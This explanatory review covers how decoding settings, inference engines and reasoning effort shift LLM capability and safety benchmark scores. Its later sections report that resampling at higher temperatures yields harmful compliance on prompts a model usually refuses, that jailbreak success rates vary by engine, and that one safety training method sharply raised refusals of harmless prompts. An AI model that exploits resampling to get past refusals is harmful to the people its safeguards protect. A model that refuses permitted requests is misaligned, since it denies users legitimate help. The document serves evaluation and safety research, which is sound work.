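Sampling helps when a model's most likely opening is wrong but the model still has a reasonable chance of answering. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of starting with a bracket that continues the instructions, and a 60% chance of starting in one of several ways that lead to an answer, each with a probability of at most 30%. Greedy decoding picks the bracket every time, while sampling at temperature 1 produces an answer 60% of the time.

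Primus-Merged's results on individual questions fit this explanation. Sampling changed whether its answer was correct on 274 questions. The net gain was 200, so 237 answers must have gone from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong. Gemma-4 mostly copied the placeholder, and Foundation-Sec mostly returned nothing. Both barely improved, probably because these faulty responses were too likely for sampling to avoid.

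When Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder, all four low-scoring models gave valid responses. The 40-point gap is therefore weak evidence about Primus-Merged's knowledge, and it would probably be much smaller with a better prompt.

### Responses that contain no answer

Berriche and colleagues found an even larger effect in RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. Its script uses a line break as a stop sequence, presumably to end the response after a one-line answer. But Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning first, and the reasoning contains a line break, so the engine stopped every response before the answer. The model scored 0.0% on all five parts of the benchmark.

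The researchers then removed the stop sequence, gave the model enough tokens to finish and discarded the reasoning before looking for an answer. Its average score rose to 85.9%.

A low length cap caused a similar failure in SecEval, a benchmark of 2,189 questions. SecEval caps each response at five tokens, which is enough for a few letters. The audit ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejected every request because it requires a cap of at least 16 tokens.

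A rejected request would normally alert the evaluator, but SecEval's script saved each error message as the model's response. The script then searched these messages for the letters A to D and occasionally found the right one, giving GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. Raising the cap to 16 tokens increased the score to 81.4%.

Random guessing gets about 25% on a test with four options and one correct answer, so a score well below that usually means answers are missing or the harness can't read them. Comparing scores with chance would have caught the problems with Primus-Merged and Qwen3.6, but it can't catch a setting that removes only a tenth of a strong model's answers.

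It also fails if the harness leaves missing answers out of the total. In one part of CTI-Bench, another benchmark in the audit, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so the official scoring rule gave it 100%, when counting every question would have given it 0.2%.

### Temperature, top-p and seeds in competition mathematics

Hochlehnert and colleagues carried out a more systematic test of individual settings. They ran nine reasoning models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and the 500 problems of MATH-500. Their standard configuration was temperature 0.8, top-p 0.9 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. They then changed one thing at a time:

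| What they varied | Largest reported change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Random seed, with the settings unchanged | 15 points |
| Computer hardware, with the settings unchanged | 8 points |

Higher temperatures generally raised peak accuracy but increased variation between runs. Higher top-p values also helped, without adding variation. Lower length caps reduced accuracy, especially on problems that needed long answers.

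Repetition loops probably cause part of the temperature effect, since the nine models included DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B distillations, which often loop under greedy decoding. The top-p test also includes greedy decoding at one end, because a top-p of 0 leaves only the most probable token.

A single run can be unreliable because scores vary with the random seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points, but chance alone would produce at most about 9 points across independent runs on 30 problems. The 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst of their 20 runs. In their later results, most AIME standard deviations were between 3 and 8 points.

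Chance also explains some of the temperature and top-p results. For AIME, the researchers averaged ten runs at each value, which reduces the standard deviation from 5 or 6 points to a little under 2. But they compared 11 temperatures, and the best and worst of 11 such averages would differ by about 5 or 6 points even if temperature had no effect. The 15-point change for temperature is well above this. The 8-point change for top-p is less convincing, because it is the largest across nine models and three benchmarks, and changing only the hardware moved scores just as much.

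The paper recommends finding the best temperature and top-p for each model, then using them for every task. This avoids favouring models that happen to suit a shared setting. But it can inflate scores if evaluators choose the temperature using the same problems they report scores on. Running AIME once at each of 11 temperatures and reporting the best score would add about 8 points by chance alone. Averaging ten runs per temperature reduces the inflation to 2 or 3 points, and choosing the temperature on a different year's problems avoids it.

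The researchers also retested several models made by further training DeepSeek's 1.5B distillation. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some benchmarks. In the retest, with ten runs per model, the original distillation scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. DeepScaleR, also built on the same distillation, kept a clear lead at 37.0%. The retest doesn't show how much of the missing gain came from decoding settings, since the prompts, software and number of runs may also have differed.

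The best recent evidence on larger models is the CyberMetric comparison, in which the scores of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-35B and Llama-3.3-70B all changed by 2 points or less. But those questions mostly test knowledge and need little reasoning, so decoding settings could still have larger effects on long mathematical problems.

### When settings matter

The largest score changes occurred when the decoding setting determined whether the response contained a readable answer. When models answered reliably under both configurations, scores usually changed by a few points.

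Decoding settings are more likely to have large effects when the answer format is strict, because a small change in wording can cause a correct answer to be counted as missing. Large models can also be affected. Primus-Nemotron, which has 70 billion parameters, gained 11 points on CyberMetric from sampling.

Tight length caps have similar effects, particularly when the cap is close to the length a model normally needs, as Verma's GSM8K test showed. Long reasoning adds to the risk, especially in small and distilled models, because longer outputs are more likely to loop, get cut off or be damaged by repetition penalties.

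Even among models of similar size, some lose accuracy as the temperature rises and others don't. La Rosa therefore ran a simple temperature test on several models first, then compared truncation rules only on those that lost accuracy. Evaluators could do the same to avoid testing every setting on every model.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) reports that the temperature ranges that work well for different questions typically overlap, so one well-chosen temperature may be enough for a whole benchmark, even if the best temperature varies by question. It tested four models of up to 20 billion parameters, with about 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, enough for a standard error of at most 1.3 points on a single question.

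Small test sets make a setting's effect hard to distinguish from luck, though they don't make the effect larger. They also make rankings fragile. Pape and colleagues compared the order of five models across 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, and in 19 the order was the same as in Transformers. The exception was GPQA Diamond under LMDeploy, where DeepSeek's 7B distillation scored half a point, or one question, higher than Qwen3 4B.

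### How often evaluators report their settings

Readers can allow for these effects only if they know the settings. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to identify 9,018 that used locally run open-weight models. Of these, 2,257 did not link to any code, and only 820 of those (36%) named the inference engine. The remaining 1,437, or 16% of the 9,018, provided neither a code link nor an engine name.

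Of the 6,098 papers that linked directly to a GitHub repository, 460 linked to one that had been deleted, was empty or contained no source code. Another 1,778 linked to code that didn't list the software it needed.

These figures measure whether authors reported the engine, not the temperature or length cap. Two studies from 2026 counted those settings directly.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared database of evaluation results from papers, leaderboards and harnesses. Averaged across its 31 source formats, 23% of entries recorded a temperature and 23% recorded a maximum output length.

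*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used records from the same database and found that even fewer reported these settings. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 93.9% lacked a temperature and 95.6% lacked a maximum output length. The two studies differ largely because Batzner and colleagues gave each format equal weight, while Reuel and colleagues counted each result, so a large leaderboard that omits the temperature had much more influence.

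Both counts probably overstate how often evaluators fail to disclose their settings, because they cover only what reached the database. Whoever copied a score from a paper may have left out a temperature given in its appendix. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outside evaluator had tested a model. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained an average of 16.6% of them. But some developers publish their settings, as DeepSeek did for its R1 distillations. The databases still fairly reflect what someone sees when comparing scores on a leaderboard.

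Readers can rarely check a score against another source. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one organization. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Sampling noise could cause many of these differences on small benchmarks, so they don't measure how much decoding settings matter.

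Benchmark documentation can also be incomplete. Berriche and colleagues checked nine parts of the testing procedure, including decoding settings, prompts and scoring rules, for each of their eight benchmarks. They could not reproduce 44 of the 72 parts from the documentation alone.

### What a report should include

To let someone else repeat a score, an evaluator should report:

- the exact model version and, for open weights, the numerical precision
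- the inference engine and its version, or the host, router and date of the test
- the temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p and penalties, along with the order in which the engine applies them
- the reasoning effort level or thinking mode
- the length cap, any stop sequences and the share of responses that hit the cap
- the full prompt and chat template, and the code that extracts and scores the answers
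- how the harness treats missing answers, failed requests and retries
- the number of questions, the number of runs and the variation between runs

For each setting, an evaluation report should say whether the evaluator chose the value, left it blank or had no control over it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) does this. It reports requesting a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but explains that two OpenAI models accepted only 1.0. It also notes that Kimi K2.5's developer lists the model's temperature as fixed and that the service used to run it doesn't report the value applied. The requests left out top-p, top-k, penalties and effort level, so the providers' defaults applied.

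Publishing the code that ran the test is safer than only describing the settings, because a description can be wrong. CyberMetric's paper lists all its decoding settings, but its script uses different ones. For hosted models, even the code may not be enough, since the host can change the model or its defaults. Pape and colleagues recommend recording any version fingerprint the service provides and treating such results as specific to the test date.

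Berriche and colleagues also recommend saving the raw responses. Other researchers can then correct a faulty answer parser without running the model again. They can also compare two configurations question by question, which is much more informative than comparing averages. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, lost 3 points on CyberMetric under sampling, a net loss of 15 questions. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 20 answers changed from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, but it could easily account for the difference if those counts were 58 and 43.

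## How decoding settings move refusal and safety scores

When a setting makes some answers better and others worse, the changes can cancel out in a benchmark's average. This matters more in a safety test than in a capability test, because one harmful answer can do damage even if the model refuses the same request nine times out of ten.

### Three quantities

A decoding setting can affect three quantities by different amounts:

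- the average refusal rate across all prompts
- the consistency of the model's decision when it receives the same prompt again
- the chance of at least one harmful answer when someone sends the same prompt many times

If each response has a probability $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ responses is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a 5% chance per response, the chance over ten responses is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

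Two models with the same average refusal rate can differ in how many prompts get at least one harmful answer over repeated attempts. Suppose one model always complies with 5 prompts out of 100 and never with the rest, while another complies 5% of the time with every prompt. Both refuse 95% of the time on average. After ten attempts at each prompt, the first model will have given harmful answers to 5 prompts and the second to about 40.

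Temperature can change the second and third quantities without changing the first. In another made-up example, a model at temperature 1 complies 5% of the time with 90 prompts and 55% of the time with 10 others. Greedy decoding picks the likelier decision each time, so the model always refuses the 90 and always complies with the 10:

| | Greedy | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate | 90% | 90% |
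| Prompts with mixed decisions over five responses | 0 | 30 |
| Prompts with at least one harmful answer in ten | 10 | 46 |

The averages match exactly only because of the numbers chosen. Greedy decoding would make the model look less safe than sampling does if more borderline prompts leaned towards compliance, and safer if fewer did.

### Early results on average refusal

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found that changing decoding settings raised harmful compliance in open models trained to refuse. Huang was also a lead author of a benchmark released the following year, which found almost no effect. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, collected 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and sampled one response to each at temperature 0.7. They then repeated the test on six models with greedy decoding:

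| Model | Requests fulfilled at 0.7 | Requests fulfilled, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 23% |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 36% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 21% |
| Vicuna-7B | 32% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 65% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 65% |

The changes go in both directions and average less than 1 point. Even the largest change, for Vicuna, is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives that model's usual rate as 35%. Other parts of the setup mattered much more. For example, leaving out the formatting tokens normally placed around Llama-2-7B prompts raised the model's rate from 14% to 44%.

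Benchmark developers have chosen different temperatures. According to Xie and colleagues, the TrustLLM benchmark uses 1.0 for generation tasks, partly to capture worst cases. MLCommons, an industry consortium, used 0.01 for *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), in which it tested 13 models through a single host, Together AI, with a cap of 500 tokens.

MLCommons said it used a low temperature because it makes responses less variable and can reduce the risk of unusual and potentially unsafe ones. Reducing that risk is a drawback in a test meant to find unsafe responses. If an opening that refuses has a 51% probability at temperature 1 and one that complies has 49%, sampling at temperature 0.01 produces the compliant one less than 2% of the time. MLCommons acknowledged that models might give more unsafe responses at higher temperatures.

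### How often the same prompt gets a different decision

Larsen (2026) measured consistency directly in *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each and top-p and top-k off, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

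A prompt counts as a flip if its five responses at one temperature don't all receive the same label:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

More than half of the average increase comes between temperatures 0 and 0.3, so a low temperature is not a close substitute for greedy decoding in this test.

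Larsen also defines a stability index, the share of a prompt's responses that have the most common label for that prompt. For example, one request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, so its index is 9/20, or 0.45. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

Within a single temperature, the average index fell from 0.977 at zero to 0.942 at 1.0, which means the most common label's average share fell from about 4.9 to 4.7 of the five responses. The flip rate looks more dramatic because a single different label among the five counts as a flip.

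Despite all these flips, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0. It was 3.0% there, about half the average of about 6% that the paper's other figures imply for all four temperatures. Larsen suggests that some responses at 1.0 were too incoherent to help with the harmful request. The study didn't measure coherence, so this is a guess, but if it is right, the drop reflects worse writing rather than greater caution.

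### How much of the instability is real

Some flips come from the judge, Claude. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5 gave the same response all five times to each of 154 prompts, but Claude labeled the responses to nine of those prompts inconsistently. If Claude were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 51 of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. Larsen left the judge's temperature unset, so Claude ran at the API's default of 1.0.

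The judge was much more consistent on Llama, giving mixed labels on only 1 of 643 such prompts, so most of the rise in Llama's flip rate from 5.1% to 23.6% is probably real.

The flip rate also depends on how partial answers, the middle label, are counted. With three separate labels, an average of 24.9% of prompts had at least one flip across their 20 responses. Counting partial answers as compliance lowers this to 17.8%. Counting them as refusals lowers it to 11.4%, so more than half of the flipping prompts never moved between full compliance and a safer response.

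The instability is concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, with full compliance in 45.9% of responses. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable. These figures appear to be for Llama 3.1 8B. If so, copyright requests account for most of its unstable prompts and nearly all of its full compliance. The model would probably look more consistent on a benchmark with few such requests, and much of the inconsistency is less alarming than readers might assume from the phrase "harmful prompts".

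Qwen3 8B's results may also depend on the length cap. The model generates reasoning before its answer unless the caller turns thinking off, and Larsen used the default prompt format with a cap of 512 tokens. A response cut off during the reasoning might contain nothing the judge would consider harmful. This could help explain why Qwen3 had a refusal rate of 92.5%, while the other three models had rates between 78.5% and 81.3%.

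### Reconciling the results

Larsen's results are compatible with Xie and colleagues' results because flips on individual prompts largely average out over a large benchmark. In the made-up example above, 30% of prompts have mixed decisions over five responses at temperature 1. But on a benchmark of 440 such prompts with one response each, the average refusal rate would have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points between runs. Xie and colleagues ran 26 open-weight models three times each at temperature 0.7 and also found little variation in the averages.

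One response per prompt is therefore usually enough to estimate an average refusal rate on a benchmark of this size, but not to establish whether a model refuses a particular request. For Llama at temperature 1.0, Larsen found that a single response matched the majority label of five responses only 90.3% of the time, and that the majority label of three matched it 94.8% of the time.

The results also help explain how changing settings could raise harmful compliance, as Huang and colleagues found, yet barely move the average in another test. Flips towards refusal offset flips towards compliance in an average, but not for someone who tries several settings and keeps any harmful answer. In Larsen's data, 13% of the combinations of model and prompt (454 of 3,504) produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses, about twice the average compliance rate. For half of these, an attacker would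 expect to need at most two attempts.

The choice of measure can also make temperature look more important. *SafeChain* (2025) scored reasoning models with Safe@K, which counts a prompt as safe only if all of several sampled responses are safe. For DeepSeek's 7B distillation, this score fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k made no significant difference. Such a score can fall because the model becomes less consistent, even if its average response is as safe as before.

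The early studies might have disagreed even if they had used the same measure. They tested different models and prompts, and some models may become less safe on average when sampled.

### Refusals at very high temperatures

Temperatures above 1 are unusual in benchmarks, but some people use them for creative writing, together with truncation rules that keep the text coherent. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested how reliably models still refuse under these settings. They ran seven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks, with ten responses per prompt at each of three temperatures. About half of the prompts were harmless requests that a model should answer.

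The researchers recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then measured how often it still refused them coherently when its responses were sampled. At temperature 2, the models did so 91.9% of the time on average, ranging from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on one benchmark to 97.9% for Gemma 4 12B on another.

This measure starts at 100% and can only fall, because it leaves out prompts that a model answered under greedy decoding but might refuse when sampled. It therefore doesn't show how much the average refusal rate changed. It also doesn't distinguish between losing a justified refusal and losing an unnecessary refusal of a harmless prompt.

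Repeated attempts had a larger effect. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of not being refused on each try, the figure would be about 57%. The actual figures are lower partly because the failures are concentrated in certain prompts, and partly because the 8.1% includes incoherent responses.

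Temperature also changes how models phrase their refusals, which can mislead a scorer that looks for stock phrases. On JailbreakBench, one of the three benchmarks, Qwen2.5 refused 91 harmful requests under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of its responses to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those, or about 21% of all the responses, no longer began like any known refusal. The judges found that only about 7% of the responses had stopped being coherent refusals, so a scorer that checked only the opening would report about three times as many lost refusals as the judges did.

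Phrase matching is unreliable even without high temperatures. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it identified 74.5% of the responses that people had labeled as refusals, while a small language model they had trained as a judge identified 91.1%. Models also word their refusals differently. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse, Qwen3-8B expressed apology or regret in 14% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 61%.

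Howard and colleagues propose a remedy. The engine starts answering each prompt with greedy decoding and, after every token, compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. As soon as the text matches none of them, the engine discards it and samples a new response at the requested temperature. If the text still matches when it ends, the engine returns the greedy refusal. For prompts the model answers, this usually takes only a few extra tokens, because the text soon stops matching any refusal opening.

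At temperature 2, the method raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent answer in ten tries fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the models answered under greedy decoding still got an ordinary high-temperature response, with a typical delay of 2% to 4%.

The method can't stop a model from fulfilling harmful requests that it already fulfills under greedy decoding, and it preserves unnecessary refusals as well as justified ones. It would also create a new hidden variable if a host adopted it without telling callers. An evaluator who requested temperature 2 would get greedy text for most refused prompts and sampled text for the rest, and might conclude that temperature hardly affects the model's refusals.

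### More reasoning and safer answers

Reasoning effort has a much larger effect in the one test that varied it directly. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which stated the full request. They hid the fragments in up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model to describe the complete procedure. To refuse, the model had to infer the full request from the fragments and recognize it as harmful.

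They ran gpt-oss-120b at its three effort levels and measured the share of responses that didn't fully carry out the harmful request:

| Length of context | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments only | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| Reported average, all lengths | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |

The reported averages rose by about 38 points from low to medium effort and by another 16 from medium to high, which also more than doubled the length of the reasoning. When only the fragments were available to read, going from medium to high effort added 1 point.

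The low-effort average doesn't fit the other figures. With three context lengths, a simple average would be 28% even if the model had given no safe responses at the middle one. The gains from higher effort appear in every row, but their exact size is uncertain.

The smaller gpt-oss-20b improved in the same way. With 16,000 tokens of context, its share of safe responses rose from 7% at low effort to 60% at medium and 76% at high. Fu and colleagues also read its chains of thought. In 72.7% of responses at low effort, the model failed to recognize the harm, compared with 13.0% at high effort. This suggests that extra reasoning helps the model recognize harm, although they point out that this may not be the only cause of the improvement.

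These gains probably don't carry over to ordinary safety benchmarks. When the harmful request appeared in one piece, gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses at least 98% of the time at every context length, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Answers that try to help but fail also count as safe in this study, so a safe response isn't always a refusal.

Reasoning effort may also have affected the study's comparison between models. The researchers say they used standard settings and greedy decoding for closed models, so GPT-5.1, which doesn't reason by default, probably answered without reasoning. It gave safe responses to 72% of the prompts that contained only fragments, compared with 91% for gpt-oss-120b, but this difference may reflect effort more than safety training.

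Other research suggests that reasoning can also make models less safe. *SafeChain* found that unsafe reasoning is likely to lead to an unsafe answer, and Fu and colleagues cite attacks that use a model's reasoning to weaken its refusals. This evidence doesn't come from comparing effort levels on the same model, so it doesn't directly contradict the gpt-oss results. A longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to notice harm but also gives an attacker more text to influence, so its effect on safety could differ between ordinary prompts and attacks designed for reasoning models.

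Turning reasoning on or off can also change the style of a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* compared four models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave fewer refusals without an explanation (9%, down from 18%) and more based on ethics (83%, up from 75%). But these changes didn't appear in every model, and the average difference in such features across all four was only 2 points.

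None of these studies measured whether higher effort makes a model refuse more harmless requests. This matters because a model can score well on harmful prompts by refusing too much. When Fu and colleagues tested a safety training method on a DeepSeek distillation, the training raised safe responses to the fragmented requests from 34.2% to 82.3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2%. Higher effort might not increase these refusals, since better reasoning could also help a model recognize that a suspicious-sounding request is harmless. Researchers could find out by running a set of harmless prompts at each effort level.

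### Jailbreak results in different engines

The choice of inference engine can also change a safety score. Pape and colleagues, whose comparison of engines exposed Ollama's hidden repetition penalty, ran two of their models on JailbreakBench as well. They measured how often attacks designed to get around a model's safety training succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B gave in to 2% of attacks in every engine, but DeepSeek's 7B distillation varied by 8.9 points:

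| Engine | Successful attacks on DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|
| vLLM | 51.8% |
| Transformers (reference) | 48.9% |
| llama.cpp | 48.2% |
| LMDeploy | 47.3% |
| SGLang | 47.1% |
| Ollama | 42.9% |

Default settings may explain part of this spread. Ollama is the outlier, and its repetition penalty and extra start token lowered its arithmetic scores. The same faults could make harmful answers less useful to an attacker, so Ollama would look safer only because these defaults made the model worse. But Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults only on GSM8K and GPQA, not on JailbreakBench, so this explanation is untested.

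Without Ollama, the engines still differ by 4.7 points. Defaults probably don't explain this gap, because vLLM and SGLang, the engines at either end of the range, had no such hidden penalty or added token. Rounding differences are a more likely cause, since an attack on this model is about as likely to succeed as to fail, and small changes in probabilities can change the result. Attacks on Llama nearly always fail, so such changes seldom affect its results.

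### Differences between hosts

No study seems to isolate hosts' decoding defaults as a cause of differences in refusal rates. The closest studies compare whole services, which differ in more than their decoding settings.

Filters outside the model can hide any effect of decoding settings, because changing the temperature can't change the outcome when a filter blocks a request before the model answers. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested language models on cybersecurity tasks and separated refusals written by the model from those imposed by the provider. For closed models, content filters and switches to a fallback model accounted for 5,586 of 5,614 recorded refusals (99.5%).

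*RefusalBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with biology research prompts. Models accessed through Anthropic's API refused far more often than others, even after controlling for task type and risk level. Because almost all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same policy code, the study attributes the difference to the service as a whole rather than to the model's weights. A difference in refusal rates between such a service and an unfiltered host would reveal nothing about their default temperatures.

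To isolate the effect of default decoding settings, an evaluator could send the same harmful and harmless prompts to several hosts of one open-weight model. Each prompt would run many times with the settings left blank and many times with the same explicit values. If the hosts' refusal rates differed with blank settings but matched with explicit ones, their defaults would be the likely cause. If the rates differed in both conditions, the evaluator would need to look for filters, added system prompts, quantization, or settings that a host ignored.
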